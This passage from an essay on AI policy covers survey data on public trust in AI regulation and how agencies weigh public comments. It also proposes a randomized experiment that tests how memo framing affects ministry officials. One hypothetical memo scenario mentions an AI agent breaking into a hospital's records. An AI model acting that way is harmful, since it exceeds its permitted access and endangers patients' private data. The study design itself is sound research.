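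Earlier surveys suggest that trust in companies depends a good deal on the question. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave technology companies an average trust score of 1.33 for managing AI in the public interest and gave the federal government 1.05 (margin of error 0.07 for each). Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries. Respondents preferred AI companies as the regulators of AI, but only 21% said they trusted technology companies to regulate themselves, perhaps because they wanted the companies' knowledge but did not trust their judgement.

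*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's views on whether current EU regulation was adequate were among the best predictors of whether they wanted legal requirements for AI. Interest in AI made people more aware of EU rules but did not directly lead them to support more of them. So a government that wants to know what the public thinks of its AI policy needs to ask about the policy rather than whether people find AI frightening.

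The OECD's survey on trust in public institutions found that 32% of people thought their government would probably adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. The question covered consultations on any subject, so the figure for AI could differ. It also measured what people expect, which may differ from what governments do. But the other 68% had a reasonable view, given how rarely officials have changed AI policy after a consultation. Low expectations can also make consultations worse, because people who think nobody will listen have little reason to respond.

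### What former regulators say they value

Tran and colleagues cite a survey by Rachel Topazian, Emma McGinty and Shelley Hearne (2024) in which the former regulators who valued data and technical recommendations had all worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Many EPA decisions depend on measurements of pollution and health. Staff who write AI policy may have fewer agreed measurements, and so may rely more on other kinds of comment.

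A critic who writes only that AI companies are unjust gives this kind of reader little to use. In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, Prasad similarly concludes from earlier research that agencies pay attention to scientific data and analysis and tend to ignore the values people express in mass campaigns. Campaign groups already cite more sources than businesses do in comments of the same length, so more footnotes probably wouldn't help them much, but suggesting exact wording for a clause might.

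Personal experience can still count as evidence. The EPA advises people to base their comments on sound reasoning, scientific evidence "and/or how you will be impacted" by a proposal. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology* also lists "shared experience" among the things regulators find effective. A tenant rejected by a screening program could name the program, give the date, attach the letter and describe what happened when she asked for a correction. Officials could check these details, which they might not learn from the company.

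Even a mass campaign of this kind sometimes succeeds. In 2022 the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, proposed limiting its coverage of an Alzheimer's treatment in a way that would have excluded people with Down syndrome. More than 1,000 of their relatives and caregivers wrote in, making up over 10% of all commenters. *A review of public comments* reports that the agency then removed the exclusion. Many of the comments were duplicates, but the proposal directly affected the people who sent them, and they asked for one change that the agency could make without giving up the rest of its policy.

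Officials are harder to persuade with arguments from principle, though not always because the arguments are weak. Data can help show how often a hiring algorithm rejects qualified people, but not how many wrongful rejections a society should accept. If officials treat every comment without data as uninformative, they may decide that second question without noticing. A critic can make the judgement harder to overlook by naming the clause that contains it and proposing a different limit.

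### Testing ministry staff

No published experiment seems to have tested how different descriptions of AI affect ministers or the staff of ministries and agencies. Surveys of other officials help only a little. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that support for regulation rose between 2022 and 2023 and was lower among Republicans. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may explain the rise, but so could other events that year. Experiments on voters can help test securitisation theory, but they can't show whether security language changes what officials put in a draft.

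Experiments on officials are hard to run because there are few officials to test. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in 2026, is designed for 1,500 survey participants, with 250 in each main group. Few governments have that many people working on AI policy. The political scientist Adam Zelizer dealt with a similar problem by testing each person several times. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes briefing about 75 members of a state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator. That produced about 300 briefings, and he could compare the same legislator's views on bills with and without a briefing.

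A government could let researchers adapt this method for a training course. Each official would read eight short memos about different AI incidents, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's records. Researchers would keep the facts of each incident the same but randomly vary whether the memo presented it as a threat to the state, a cost to the economy or an injury to patients. Officials would then choose from the same list of responses, including secret testing, investment in cyber defence, independent audits and compensation. They would also decide which outside groups to consult and how long the public should have to comment, which would test the prediction that security language leads officials to exclude critics.

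To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of officials who chose independent audits, the researchers would need about 385 answers for each of the three frames, or 1,155 in all. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If each official read eight memos, 145 officials would be enough. The real number would be somewhat different because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, but several ministries together could probably find that many people.

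A second part could test comments by having officials read a draft rule and a request to change one clause, supported by statistics, a personal account or an argument from principle. The researchers would randomly attribute the request to an AI company or a campaign group. If officials accepted the same request more often from the company, better evidence couldn't explain the difference.

Officials in such a study would know that researchers were watching, and they would face no pressure from ministers or company executives. The ministry could make at least one choice more realistic by letting them pick the guests for a roundtable it already planned to hold.
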